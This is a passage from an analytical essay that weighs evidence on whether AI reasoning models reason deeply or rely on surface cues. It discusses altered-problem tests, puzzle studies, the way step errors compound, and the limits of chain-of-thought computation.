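Sébastien Bubeck thinks the results are enough to show the models' ability. He told Quanta Magazine that OpenAI is trying to build models that solve problems that matter, and that discussing what they can do is more productive than looking for reasons to discount it. Reasoning models had won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and OpenAI's had solved the unit distance problem, the geometry problem of May 2026, in a single attempt.

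Bubeck dismisses the sceptical papers of summer 2025, and says he would put "scientific" in big air quotes. The best known is Apple's puzzle study, in which the accuracy of reasoning models collapsed on harder puzzles. Bubeck calls its results wrong and blames a quirk in the training of models that are now obsolete. He says that models from GPT-5.5 onwards do not have the problem.

Bubeck is right that the age of the models matters. Every researcher who spoke to Quanta accepted that negative findings, especially about small open models, may not carry over to the newest commercial ones. If a newer model of the same basic design can do a task, then it is false that language models as such cannot do it. But Bubeck said only that it would be interesting to revisit Apple's results, and did not point to anyone who had. Outsiders also cannot easily check his account of the geometry proof. He says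 that OpenAI released the chain of thought, but the company released a summary that two human experts had rewritten with the help of another OpenAI model.

There is a more general argument for depth that doesn't require taking OpenAI's word for how its models work. Suppose that a problem is new, so its solution is not in the training data, and that it takes many steps, each depending on the one before. Suppose also that nothing in its wording gives the answer away. A model that followed surface cues might get many of the steps right, but its errors would add up. If each step is right with probability *p*, and any error ruins the result, the chance of completing *n* steps is

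*p*^*n*.

The chance of getting all 50 steps right is about half of one percent if each step is 90% reliable, and about 60% if each is 99% reliable. A model that regularly solves such problems must either make very few errors or find and correct them. Surface cues are unlikely to make it that reliable at every step, and finding errors is the self-checking that critics say is missing.

The argument is strong, but actual successes don't always meet its conditions. A problem that nobody has solved may still resemble solved ones closely enough for a combination of familiar techniques to work. Many attempts and a good checker can also make up for unreliable steps. If one attempt succeeds with probability *q*, the chance that at least one of *k* independent attempts succeeds is

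1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*.

A model that solves a problem in only 1% of attempts has a better than 99% chance of solving it at least once in 500. So it matters that the geometry problem took one attempt and that, by Bubeck's account, the model had no outside checker.

A single success also doesn't show how often the model reasons that well. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google whose lab published results similar to Apple's, told Quanta that an AI system should be able to apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not anyone calls this reasoning. The most impressive results come from mathematics, where the problem states its assumptions and a proof is either correct or not. These results are therefore only indirect evidence about diagnosis.

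In *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, Kempt and Lavie (2026) argue on philosophical grounds that imitating reasoning can be a way of doing it, much as a child who copies the procedure for long division without understanding it still gets the right quotient. In 2021 the linguist Emily Bender and her colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots", meaning that they string likely words together without understanding them. Kempt and Lavie think this was a fair description of early models but not of reasoning models, which can write out a step, detect that it fails and try another, and so get information from their own output.

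They also cite Merrill and Sabharwal's proof that models of the standard design can solve a strictly larger class of problems with a chain of thought than in a single step. This is some evidence against the idea that the extra tokens only help the model retrieve what it learned in training, although the proof covers only what a chain of thought makes possible, not how any particular model uses one.

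Kempt and Lavie suggest asking whether model reasoning is human-level rather than whether it is human-like. A process can be very unlike ours without being worse. This is a reasonable answer to critics who treat every difference from people as a defect, and it applies to some of the differences on Quattrociocchi's list. Kempt and Lavie add that the parrot image can be dangerous, because people who believe it may underestimate the models' abilities and the risks of using them.

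However, they concede that models lack common sense and grounding in the world, which makes the models' reasoning brittle. A model may treat two cases alike because the descriptions are similar, even though the causes are different. In effect, they accept that models can still be shallow in the sense of relying on surface cues and not understanding causes. Their defence works best against the charge that models can manage only a few steps of reasoning.

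### That the contrast is badly drawn

When a model solves one version of a problem but fails another with the same structure, critics often conclude that it was only matching patterns. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, point out that this conclusion assumes people would not fail in the same way. They tested the assumption with short everyday scenarios that anyone should be able to follow.

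In one scenario, Chicago is north of Ali, Ali turns around, and the participant has to say whether Chicago is now north or south of Ali. The answer is still north, as it would be if a painting were north of Ali instead. Someone using an abstract model of compass directions should find the two versions equally easy. But the 142 online participants got 64% of such questions right when they involved distant things such as cities, and 58% when they involved nearby things such as paintings. Across all the scenarios they averaged 71%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing between the two options.

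Changing a single word sometimes greatly changed how many participants answered correctly. In one question, coffee is on the table and Ali turns on the stove, and 79% of participants correctly said that the coffee gets colder. When stew replaced the coffee, fewer than 1% said that the stew gets colder. Inattention doesn't seem to explain such errors, because people in a second group who saw a question again after getting it wrong tended to get it wrong again, and wrote justifications for their answers.

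The 46 language models in the study had trouble with many of the same types of question as people did. A mid-sized version of Google's open model Gemma 4 matched people most closely. Its results across question types had a correlation of 0.89 with human accuracy, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

Studdiford and Lupyan then looked for the source of the resemblance in the models' attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of the text to another. They swapped in a head's activity from a slightly different scenario to see what the head responded to. Some heads responded mainly to the relation, such as "north of", and others mainly to the particular content, such as the painting. The model's answers became much less like people's when the researchers switched off the content-sensitive heads. Switching off the relation-sensitive heads reduced the resemblance less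 than switching off heads at random.

Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that the models respond as people do because they match patterns, and that people probably rely heavily on pattern matching too. If such errors mean that models don't really reason, then people don't either. Studdiford and Lupyan don't consider pattern matching a poor substitute for reasoning. The details matter in most everyday situations, so ignoring them in favour of an abstract rule seldom helps. Abstraction is useful in arithmetic and formal logic, but people find it hard and often turn to diagrams or pen and paper. A chain of thought may help a model in a similar way.

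This is a good reply to the claim that inconsistent answers prove a model cannot reason, but it doesn't establish that people and models reason alike. Researchers can switch off parts of a model but can't do the same to a person, so the conclusion about people rests on similar errors, which can have different causes. The resemblance was also weaker in the best models. DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 87%, and both avoided many of the mistakes that people made, while the Gemma model that matched people best scored only 61%. The experiment is therefore better evidence about why middling models make human-like errors than about how the strongest models avoid them.

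It also provides little evidence about experts, because the participants were ordinary people answering questions that need no training. Experts rely on patterns too, but they often test what a pattern suggests, as the physicist in Chi and colleagues' study did. Studdiford and Lupyan accept that people can reconsider an answer and see that they were wrong. If experts and models both begin by matching patterns, the difference in depth may come from how well they check the result.

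Others object to the contrast because models have no single depth to compare with an expert's. *The Deterministic Horizon* reports that leading models become less accurate when a task requires an exact chain of more than roughly 19 to 31 steps. Yet models have solved research problems in mathematics. People in the field call this unevenness "jagged intelligence". Human experts are uneven too, as Elstein found with doctors.

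Depth almost certainly varies by task, but knowing this helps a doctor who wants to use a model only if they can tell in advance where it will be shallow. On Kambhampati's account, a model will be shallow wherever its training had no reliable check. *The Deterministic Horizon* traces the failures to a limit on how much exact information a model can keep track of as it works.

Two other papers object to the terms of the debate. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) argues that "reasoning" in language models is not meaningfully separate from inference, and that researchers should study measurable properties of how a model draws conclusions under uncertainty. *Beyond Epistemia* (2026) accepts Quattrociocchi's warning about persuasive text but rejects the comparison behind it, between a model and a sequence of human stages. Both objections could make research more precise, but people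 deciding whether to consult a model or a lawyer can still compare the two on the same task without settling what reasoning is.

### Where the views part

The most direct disagreement is about whether models follow surface cues or the structure of a problem. If Kambhampati is right, disguising or altering a problem should lower even strong models' scores, at least outside the range of their training. That drop should largely disappear as models improve if Bubeck is right. Studdiford and Lupyan's results suggest that people should take the same altered tests, since a drop in a model's score is weak evidence of shallower reasoning if people's scores drop as far.

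Kambhampati and Bubeck both expect the number of steps a model can take to grow, so growth does less to decide between their views than it might seem. They disagree about what it means. A model that has learned a procedure should be able to apply it to problems longer than any it trained on, whereas a model that retrieves approximate solutions should start to fail on problems only slightly beyond the familiar ones. A fair test also has to distinguish not knowing the procedure from making a slip in a long calculation, which people do too.

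The *role of the written chain* matters most to Kambhampati's account. If the tokens only help the model retrieve what it learned in training, researchers should be able to replace them with wrong or irrelevant text without losing much accuracy. If the model reasons through the written steps, changing a step that the conclusion depends on should change the conclusion. The chain's role may differ between easy problems, which a model could solve without writing anything, and hard ones.

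*Originality* is harder to measure. The proofs of 2026 are the best evidence for depth, but a proof can be new because it contains a new idea or because it combines known ideas that no one person knew well enough to put together. A model with great breadth and modest depth could produce the second kind. Mathematicians also build on known ideas, so finding familiar parts in a proof does not show which kind it is.

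Finally, studies of *performance against professionals*, such as doctors and lawyers, test each view outside the area where its evidence is strongest. Bubeck's best evidence comes from mathematics, Studdiford and Lupyan's from everyday situations, and Kambhampati's largely from puzzles with a formal solution. Diagnosis and legal analysis differ from all of these because the facts are often incomplete and even experts may disagree about the answer.

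## Whether models follow surface cues or the structure of a problem

Researchers have built altered-problem tests, in which familiar patterns mislead, from riddles, school arithmetic, analogies and medical exam questions.

Psychologists were altering tests to check for reliance on surface cues long before language models existed. In an interview with Quanta Magazine, Melanie Mitchell argued that AI researchers should borrow from the study of babies and animals, and she cited Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s by tapping out answers with his hoof. When the psychologist Oskar Pfungst used questioners who did not know the answers, Hans began to fail. He had been reacting to small movements that people made when he reached the right number of taps.

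### What makes an altered problem a fair test

Pfungst's change left the sums as hard as before, but changes to written problems often make them harder. A lower score may then reflect the added difficulty rather than reliance on surface cues. The altered problem also needs one right answer, because a reader who sees a famous riddle with one word changed could reasonably suspect a misprint and answer the original.

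Giving the altered problems to people helps to detect both faults. In *Response* (2023), Damian Hodel and Jevin West tested GPT-3 on altered analogy problems and used people's scores only to confirm that the problems were valid. But Studdiford and Lupyan found that people follow surface cues too, so researchers also need people's scores to compare with the models' scores.

Experiments that compare people with language models should give both the same instructions. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) describes research in which several early language models did worse than chance at matching verbs to subjects in sentences such as "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are for his car". People generally do better, but the people in such experiments had received instructions and the models had not. When Lampinen put two solved examples before each question, a newer model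 did at least as well as people. The newer model was also larger, which may explain part of the improvement.

### Altered arithmetic

In *GSM-Symbolic*, the best-known test of this kind in mathematics, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple (2024) turned 100 school problems from GSM8K into templates and filled each with new names and numbers 50 times. In another version, they added a fact that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer.

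| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Irrelevant fact added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85% | 81% | 18% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87% | 79% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 95% | 63% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 93% | 77% |

Changing the names and numbers in the problems made little difference to the strongest models. Most of the smaller ones did somewhat worse, perhaps because some of the original problems were in their training data. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that these drops would not be statistically significant under the assumptions some critics prefer.

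Adding one or two conditions to the problems reduced Gemma 2 9B's score by almost half. This is only weak evidence that the model follows surface cues, because longer problems take more work to solve. The strongest model in the study, o1-preview, still solved 94% of the longest problems.

The irrelevant facts lowered accuracy much more. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Several models did no better when first shown eight solved versions of the same problem, all without the irrelevant fact.

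These problems may not be fair, because exam questions seldom include a fact for no reason, and a reader might think that the small kiwis are not supposed to count. Other problems are less ambiguous. In one, Liam is buying school supplies at listed prices, which were 10% lower last year, and the model has to work out what he should pay now. o1-preview used last year's prices. This looks like a clear case of following a cue, since a percentage in a school problem usually calls for a multiplication. But Mirzadeh and colleagues gave the problems only to models, so we don't know from their study how many people would make the same mistakes.

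### Shuffled alphabets and moved blanks

Lewis and Mitchell (2024) tested people in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They wanted to check a report by the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu that GPT-3 matched or beat university students on several kinds of analogy problem.

In one kind of letter-string problem, the letters a b c d become a b c e, and the solver has to change i j k l in the same way, to i j k m. Lewis and Mitchell shuffled some letters of the alphabet, or replaced the alphabet with a row of symbols, and printed the new order above each problem. On the simplest problems, people did about as well with the strange alphabets as with the normal one, while the models did much worse. Averaged over all the alphabets, people got 75% of these problems right, GPT-3 49% and GPT-4 45%. This difference between people and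 models shrank on harder problems, where people did badly too.

Another kind of problem shows a three-by-three grid of numbers with one cell blank, normally the bottom right, and the solver has to work out the missing number from the pattern. With the blank in that corner, GPT-4 solved 81% of the problems and people solved 72%. When Lewis and Mitchell moved the blank to a random cell, GPT-4 fell to 48%, while people scored 77%. GPT-4 could identify the blank's position, so it had not misread the grid. It may have depended on the blank coming last, which turns the problem into continuing a text. GPT-4 still scored 79% when they left the blank in the corner and replaced the digits with symbols, so it evidently hadn't just memorised familiar rows of numbers.

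GPT-4 was also sensitive to the order of the answers. In a third set of problems, the solver reads a story and picks which of two other stories has the same pattern of causes. In Webb and colleagues' original data, GPT-4 chose correctly for 16 of 18 stories when the right answer came first and for 11 when it came second. Lewis and Mitchell found this order effect in GPT-4 but not in people.

In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024), Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied to Hodel and West and to an earlier report of the shuffled-alphabet results. They argued that shuffled-alphabet problems test counting as well as analogy. To find which letter comes two places after another, the solver has to count along an unfamiliar list, and language models were known to count badly. So they let GPT-4 write and run code, which it used to look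 up the letters' positions. It worked out the analogy itself and did about as well as people. Without code, it did significantly worse.

In their reply, Webb and colleagues make a good case that the altered problems were harder for a model for reasons that have little to do with analogy. But their test doesn't quite isolate counting, because they told the version without code to give only its answer, while the version with code usually wrote out a long chain of thought, which could have helped by itself. Counting also doesn't explain why GPT-4 did so much worse when the blank moved. Lewis and Mitchell asked for direct answers and tested no reasoning models, so we can learn little from their results about models that write out their reasoning first.

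### Right answers from unintended rules

Altering a problem exposes reliance on a surface cue only if the alteration makes that cue misleading. Another way to look for cues is to ask the solver to state the rule it used. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025), a study from Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute, did this with three reasoning models: OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.

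Researchers tested o3 on ConceptARC, a set of 480 visual puzzles built around 16 simple concepts such as "inside and outside". Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after some change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. GPT-4 had solved only 25% of these puzzles two years earlier, according to *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023). o3 solved 76% when it received the grids as tables of digits, with each digit standing for a colour. People, who saw the grids as pictures, solved 73% on their first attempt.

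Each model had to state its rule in words along with its answer. The team classified every rule by hand as the one the puzzle's designers intended, a different one that still fits the examples, or one that doesn't fit them. In one puzzle, the intended rule is to pick the colour in the middle. Claude instead took the second smallest of the least common digits. This rule fitted every example and gave the right answer, although the digits were arbitrary labels for colours.

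About 27% of the correct answers from o3 and Gemini came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 19% of Claude's and 7% of people's. The human figure is less certain because the team could not classify 19% of the rules people gave for correct answers. Excluding those rules raises the human figure to about 9%, still well below the models' figures. The cause of the difference is less clear, since Beger and colleagues acknowledge that people might have used the same shortcuts if they had seen only tables of digits.

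An unintended rule that fits every example isn't a mistake in itself, but it's less likely than the intended rule to work on the next grid. Beger and colleagues' figures imply that o3's answer was right about 96% of the time when it stated the intended rule, but only about 55% of the time when it stated an unintended rule that fitted the examples. Puzzle scores therefore reflect much, but not all, of the models' reliance on surface cues.

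These figures rest on the assumption that the models used the rules they stated. The team found that the answer grid matched the stated rule in over 90% of the cases they checked, which makes the assumption plausible but doesn't prove it. The models also did not always use the same kind of rule when given the same puzzle again. When the researchers ran 48 of the tests three times, the model's rule fell into the same class all three times in only a little over half of them. A model that used a shortcut in one run could often find the intended rule in another.

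Low scores can also mislead, by understating how often a model finds the intended rule. When o3 was given the puzzles as images, it solved 29% of them, even with software to help it analyse the images. But it stated the intended rule for 40%, so it had often found the rule and then failed to produce the right grid.

Beger and colleagues tested whether a newer model depended on the digits by replacing them with symbols such as "&" and "#" in two related sets of puzzles. The average score of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 over two runs fell from 79% to 65% on the easier set and from 23% to 15% on the harder one, probably because it had been trained on such puzzles with digits. But it still solved about four fifths as many of the easier puzzles as before, so most of its success on that set did not depend on the digits.

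In a November 2026 follow-up, *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues tested whether models can apply a rule repeatedly. They generated 1,600 new puzzles on the same 16 concepts, with ten test grids for each instead of three. They used only models that anyone can download, which are not the strongest available. The best model got 63% of the grids right, but every model got all ten right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. If the best model had either fully grasped each rule or missed it completely, the two figures would be about the same. If it had an independent 63% chance on each grid, it would get all ten right on only about 1% of the puzzles. The actual result lies between these two cases, which suggests that the models often had a rule that was partly right or that they applied unreliably.

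Mondorf and colleagues also examined how the models represent the puzzles internally. Puzzles that required the same operation, such as moving or recolouring an object, tended to cluster even when they looked different and followed different rules. This is a little like how physicists group problems by the law that governs them, and it suggests that models represent more than appearances. But the puzzles mostly didn't cluster by the broader concepts they were about, such as whether one thing is inside another.

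### Easy questions for the newest models

*Humanity's First Exam*, a Google study by Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), tested 18 models, including the strongest current ones, in November 2026. It used 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four, with an original and three variants. The variants change things like the names, the order of the clauses or the layout of a picture, and may change the answer, but the logic stays the same.

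The researchers kept a question only if at least one of a handful of earlier models had got it wrong at least once. The exam is therefore weak evidence of how often models fail on everyday questions. Still, 16 of the 18 models came out after the researchers had finished writing the questions, so those 16 did not affect which questions were included.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. They averaged 86% on the stricter measure, which requires four correct answers to each of the four questions in a group, or 16 in all. A model that was right 97% of the time and made independent errors would get all 16 right only about 61% of the time (0.97^16), so the models were far more consistent than they would be if their errors were independent.

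They did better because their errors were concentrated on a few questions. A question that a model always gets wrong spoils only one group, whereas the same number of errors scattered at random would spoil several. Kelly and colleagues attribute about half of the shortfall on the strict measure, averaged across the 18 models, to questions that a model got wrong on all six tries. The other half came from questions that a model got right on only some tries, so chance slips can explain that half.

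The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, was right on all four tries for 97.5% of the questions and on at least one try for 97.9%, so its answers hardly varied. It got about 2% of the questions wrong every time, and these account for nearly all of the 8% of groups it missed. Asking such a model again, or taking a majority vote of its answers, would catch almost none of these errors.

In most of the groups that a leading model failed, it only ever got one of the four questions wrong, although all four had the same logic. Different models often failed on the same question. In one group about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models got the same variant wrong, while the other three questions produced very few errors. If the models had lacked the underlying ability, they should have failed the other questions too, so something about the particular wording or picture must have caused the errors.

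Kelly and colleagues had another AI model sort the wrong answers by cause, and it attributed 73% of them to errors of visual perception, mainly misjudged positions and miscounted objects. A second model agreed about the cause in 84% of cases. These errors are poor evidence of shallow reasoning, because someone who miscounts the mugs in a picture may still reason well about the resulting number.

Surface cues of the kind the older tests examined played a smaller part. In 8% of the wrong answers, the model solved the well-known version of a puzzle or accepted a false assumption in the question. These made up less than 1% of all the answers the 18 models gave. But few of the questions had a well-known version, so the rate on those that did could be much higher. GPT-6.2 Astra was consistently right on 98% of the groups in mathematics and symbol manipulation and 89% of those in language and everyday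 reasoning. The second figure is based on only 18 groups, of which the model failed about two.

This partly supports Bubeck's view that the old failures fade as models improve. It doesn't refute Kambhampati, since a model could also do well on easy text questions by having trained on so many of them. The exam's variants are too close to ordinary questions to distinguish between these explanations.

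People answered less reliably than the exam's name suggests. They got 91% of the original questions right, which is lower than the best models' scores. Even that figure is inflated, because the researchers discarded any original question that fewer than three of the four people who tried it could solve. People did worst on the mathematical and verbal questions and best on the pictures, while the models did the opposite. People also accepted false assumptions, as when three of four named a real treaty in answer to a question about an event that had never happened. Kelly and colleagues did not give people the variants or ask them the same question repeatedly, so there is no human figure to compare with the models' 86%.

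Even the models' weakness with pictures depends on which questions are asked. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash was consistently right on only 42% of the picture groups in this exam. On the picture questions in *HumanVQA* (2026), it missed 28 that people got right but correctly answered at least 32 that people missed.

Written reasoning helped much more with mathematics and symbol manipulation than with pictures. At its high setting, Gemini 4 Carbon wrote an average of about 6,600 tokens of reasoning per question and was consistently right on 98% of the groups in mathematics and symbol manipulation. At its low setting, it wrote about 30 tokens and was consistently right on 55%. On picture groups, switching to the low setting lowered its score only from 70% to 67%. The extra failures in mathematics don't necessarily come from following surface cues, because 30 tokens may be too few to write out all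 the steps.

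## How many steps a model can take

A model's design limits how many dependent steps it can take in one forward pass. When it writes its steps down, the number it can take also depends on how often it makes mistakes.

### Steps within one forward pass

Suppose someone turns a twenty-sided die several times and calls out each turn. The die can end up in any of 60 orientations. To work out which one, a listener has to combine the turns in order, not just count how often each occurred.

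*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) used a problem with this structure to measure how many steps fit into one pass. Each layer can use only what the layers below it have computed. A longer prompt gives every layer more to process in parallel, but it doesn't add layers. Without writing anything down, small models with two layers kept track of about the first 8 turns, those with four layers about 30, and those with eight about 110. A model can handle more turns than it has layers because one layer can combine many neighbouring turns at once, and the next layer can combine the results.

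Models trained to write down the orientation after every turn got every list right, including lists of 128 turns, the longest in the experiment.

Some long lists don't require many dependent steps. If the turns are those of a clock hand, their order doesn't matter, so a model can add them all up in a single pass. The small models did this perfectly without writing out any intermediate steps. So the number of steps a person would take is a poor guide to the number a problem requires.

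Training can also fail to teach a model something it could do in one pass. For another set of turns, mathematicians know a method that fits into one pass, but the models never learned it and got only a quarter of the answers right. Models that wrote down only some of the intermediate orientations did no better than guessing, although one pass can handle several turns.

### What writing adds

When a model writes a token, a result from its top layer becomes input for its bottom layer, and the next pass can build on it. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) studied how much this adds to what transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, can compute. They found that it depends on how fast the number of written tokens grows with the length of the input, *n*.

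*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022), by the same two researchers, showed that a transformer that writes no tokens before its answer can solve only problems that a circuit of fixed depth can solve. Such a transformer almost certainly can't decide, for every map of one-way streets, whether a route leads from one point to another. This assumes that certain classes of problem differ, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved. If the number of tokens grows only with the logarithm of the input length *n*, so that doubling the input adds a fixed number of tokens, the transformer gains little. If it grows in proportion to *n*, the transformer can follow any process that reads symbols one by one and moves between a fixed number of states, as in the problem with the die. If it can grow as any fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³, transformers can solve exactly the problems that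 an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, which is the usual definition of a tractable problem.

To state this formally, let CoT(*t*(*n*)) be the set of yes-or-no problems that some transformer can decide after writing *t*(*n*) tokens. TIME(*t*(*n*)) and SPACE(*t*(*n*)) are the sets that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can decide in about that many steps or with about that much memory. Then

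TIME(*t*(*n*)) ⊆ CoT(*t*(*n*)) ⊆ SPACE(*t*(*n*) + log *n*),

and, ignoring logarithmic factors,

CoT(*t*(*n*)) ⊆ TIME(*t*(*n*)² + *n*²).

The first inclusion means that a model can imitate *t* steps of a computer by writing *t* tokens. The other two set upper limits on what the model can compute with those tokens.

The proof of the first inclusion uses an idealised transformer that differs slightly from the standard design. It also shows only that suitable network settings exist, and training may not find them. Above all, these results describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, so researchers have to test whether a particular model with a hundred layers can solve a particular five-step problem.

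### What models solve without writing anything

A question such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" takes two steps to answer. Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. A model that has to answer immediately must recall the first fact and use it to look up the second in a single forward pass.

Early results were mixed. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that models such as GPT-4o could not combine two invented facts learned in extra training, though they could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. In 2023, the researcher Leo Gao predicted that models would continue to do poorly on such questions. One of Gao's test questions was the atomic number of uranium plus the age at which Euler died.

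Greenblatt, in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, found that Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro answered that question correctly in all 128 attempts. On a larger set of questions that chain real facts together, Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of the two-step questions and 34% of the three-step questions right, compared with 9.7% and 3.9% for GPT-4. Every model was close to chance on four-step questions.

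Gemini 3 Pro did this well only when it first read the numbers from 1 to 300, placed after the question as filler. Without them it scored 46% and 18%. The filler's content is fixed in advance, so it can't carry a result from one pass to the next, but it gives each layer more positions to work in. The model therefore probably already had enough layers for two or three steps and was failing for other reasons, one of which is recall. When Greenblatt put the necessary facts in the prompt as tables and repeated the problem, Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answered all the two-step and three-step questions and more than 75% of the four-step ones.

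Gemini's figures are slightly uncertain because users cannot turn off its reasoning. Greenblatt counted an answer as wrong if the response included any reasoning, but there is a small chance that the model sometimes reasoned without showing it.

Results in mathematics are similar. In *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, Greenblatt estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could immediately answer half of the problems that take a good student about 3.5 minutes, and that this time had been doubling every nine months. The student times are rough because the model estimated them itself. He and colleagues also had four smaller open models write out a chain of thought, then replaced it with filler before the models answered. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, this lowered accuracy by 52 to 60 percentage points, to between 13% and 33%. Some of the remaining correct answers may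 be memorized, since the problems have been public for years.

A current model's instant answer is therefore shallow in the sense that it takes few steps, at least when each step requires recalling something. This matters less than it did in 2023, because most current models write out their reasoning before they answer when users allow it.

### How errors add up

A model that writes out its steps can do more reasoning than fits into one pass, but it can also make a mistake at any step. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, for example, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of *N* disks takes at least 2^*N* − 1 moves, so ten disks take at least 1,023.

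By the earlier formula *p*^*n*, where *p* is the chance of getting each step right, a model that gets 99.9% of moves right would solve the ten-disk puzzle in about 36% of attempts (0.999^1023). At 99% per move, it would succeed about once in 29,000 attempts, and at 99.99% it would succeed 90% of the time.

The number of steps at which the chance of success falls to one half is roughly

0.69 / (1 − *p*).

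If errors are independent, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time has about an even chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of completing 693. Cutting the error rate to a tenth lets the model take ten times as many steps, even though the two models would look almost the same on a five-step problem. A small, steady error rate can therefore cause a sudden collapse on long problems, and a modest improvement in reliability can cause a sudden gain.

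Real models can do worse than this formula predicts. He and colleagues also described the problem with 60 orientations in words to Qwen3-32B, an open reasoning model. With a full chain of thought, it solved 62% of the four-turn problems, which implies about 89% accuracy per turn. At that rate it should have solved 38% of the eight-turn problems and 24% of the twelve-turn ones. It solved only 29% of the eight-turn problems and at most 7.5% of the twelve-turn ones, so its accuracy per turn fell as the number of turns increased.

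Checking pulls in the other direction. Suppose that a model makes an error with probability *e* at each step, notices a fraction *c* of its errors and redoes those steps. If it never rejects a correct step, and each new try is independent of the last, the chance that an error remains in a finished step is

*e*(1 − *c*) / (1 − *ec*).

If a model makes errors on 0.1% of steps and its checks catch nine in ten of them, the effective error rate falls to about 0.01%. This raises its chance of solving the ten-disk puzzle from 36% to 90%. A reasoner that checks its work can therefore correctly complete many more steps than one that is equally accurate at each step but doesn't check. Checking too little is a kind of shallowness, and it also causes failures on long problems.

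*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) split a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi into its 1,048,575 moves, asked a small OpenAI model for each move separately and chose among repeated answers by vote. The system made no mistakes. But the researchers had given the model the strategy, so it only had to carry it out. Voting also depends on errors varying from one try to the next, which GPT-6.2 Astra's errors on Google's exam did not.

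### Apple's puzzle study

*The Illusion of Thinking*, published in June 2025 by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, reports the best-known experiment on long problems. The experiment used four puzzles that researchers can make longer without changing the rules: the Tower of Hanoi, jumping checkers past each other, stacking blocks, and getting pairs of people across a river with restrictions on who may be together. A program checked every move. The experiment mainly compared two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking and DeepSeek-R1, with versions of the same models that answered without a long chain of thought.

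On the easiest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and wrote far less. On puzzles of medium difficulty, the reasoning models were clearly ahead. On the hardest ones, the accuracy of both fell to zero. As the puzzles approached that difficulty, the reasoning models also began to write less, although they were well below their output limit. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi made almost no difference, which is evidence against the view that they failed only because they could not find the method.

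Alex Lawsen responded to Apple within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. Lawsen objected that the largest puzzles require more moves than a model can write out, and that models sometimes wrote that they were stopping for that reason. Several models did well when asked instead for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks. Lawsen also objected that the river puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, so Apple had marked models wrong for not solving unsolvable puzzles.

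Lawsen was right about the river puzzle, so the results for six or more pairs should not count. The objection about length is weaker. The solution to the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi fits within the output limit if each move takes about ten tokens, so the limit can't explain failures at that size. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela and colleagues removed the length problem by letting models solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, and the models still had trouble at around eight disks. The researchers also found that models could get more than a hundred pairs across the river when the puzzle had a solution.

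The number of moves didn't predict where the models failed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could solve the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but not the river puzzle with three pairs, which takes 11. The Apple team suggested that the model had seen few examples of the river puzzle in training. Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that the team's paper had shown the limit he calls the inference horizon.

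Compounding errors explain part of the collapse, since a model that makes one mistake every few hundred moves will rarely solve the ten-disk puzzle. They don't explain why the models wrote less as the puzzles got harder. People might also fail if they had to recite a thousand moves without a board, but Apple didn't test people on the puzzles. Even setting aside Bubeck's assurance that the strongest current models don't have this problem, the study is now weak evidence about them because it tested models that are several generations old.

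### Tasks that take people hours

Puzzles isolate the number of steps, but few people need a model to move disks. METR measures longer and more realistic work. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, most of them in software, and has AI agents attempt the same ones. It then fits a curve to each agent's results. If *t* is the time that a task takes a person, the curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

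where *h* is the time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

| Model | Released | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 50 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | nearly 2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 50 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |

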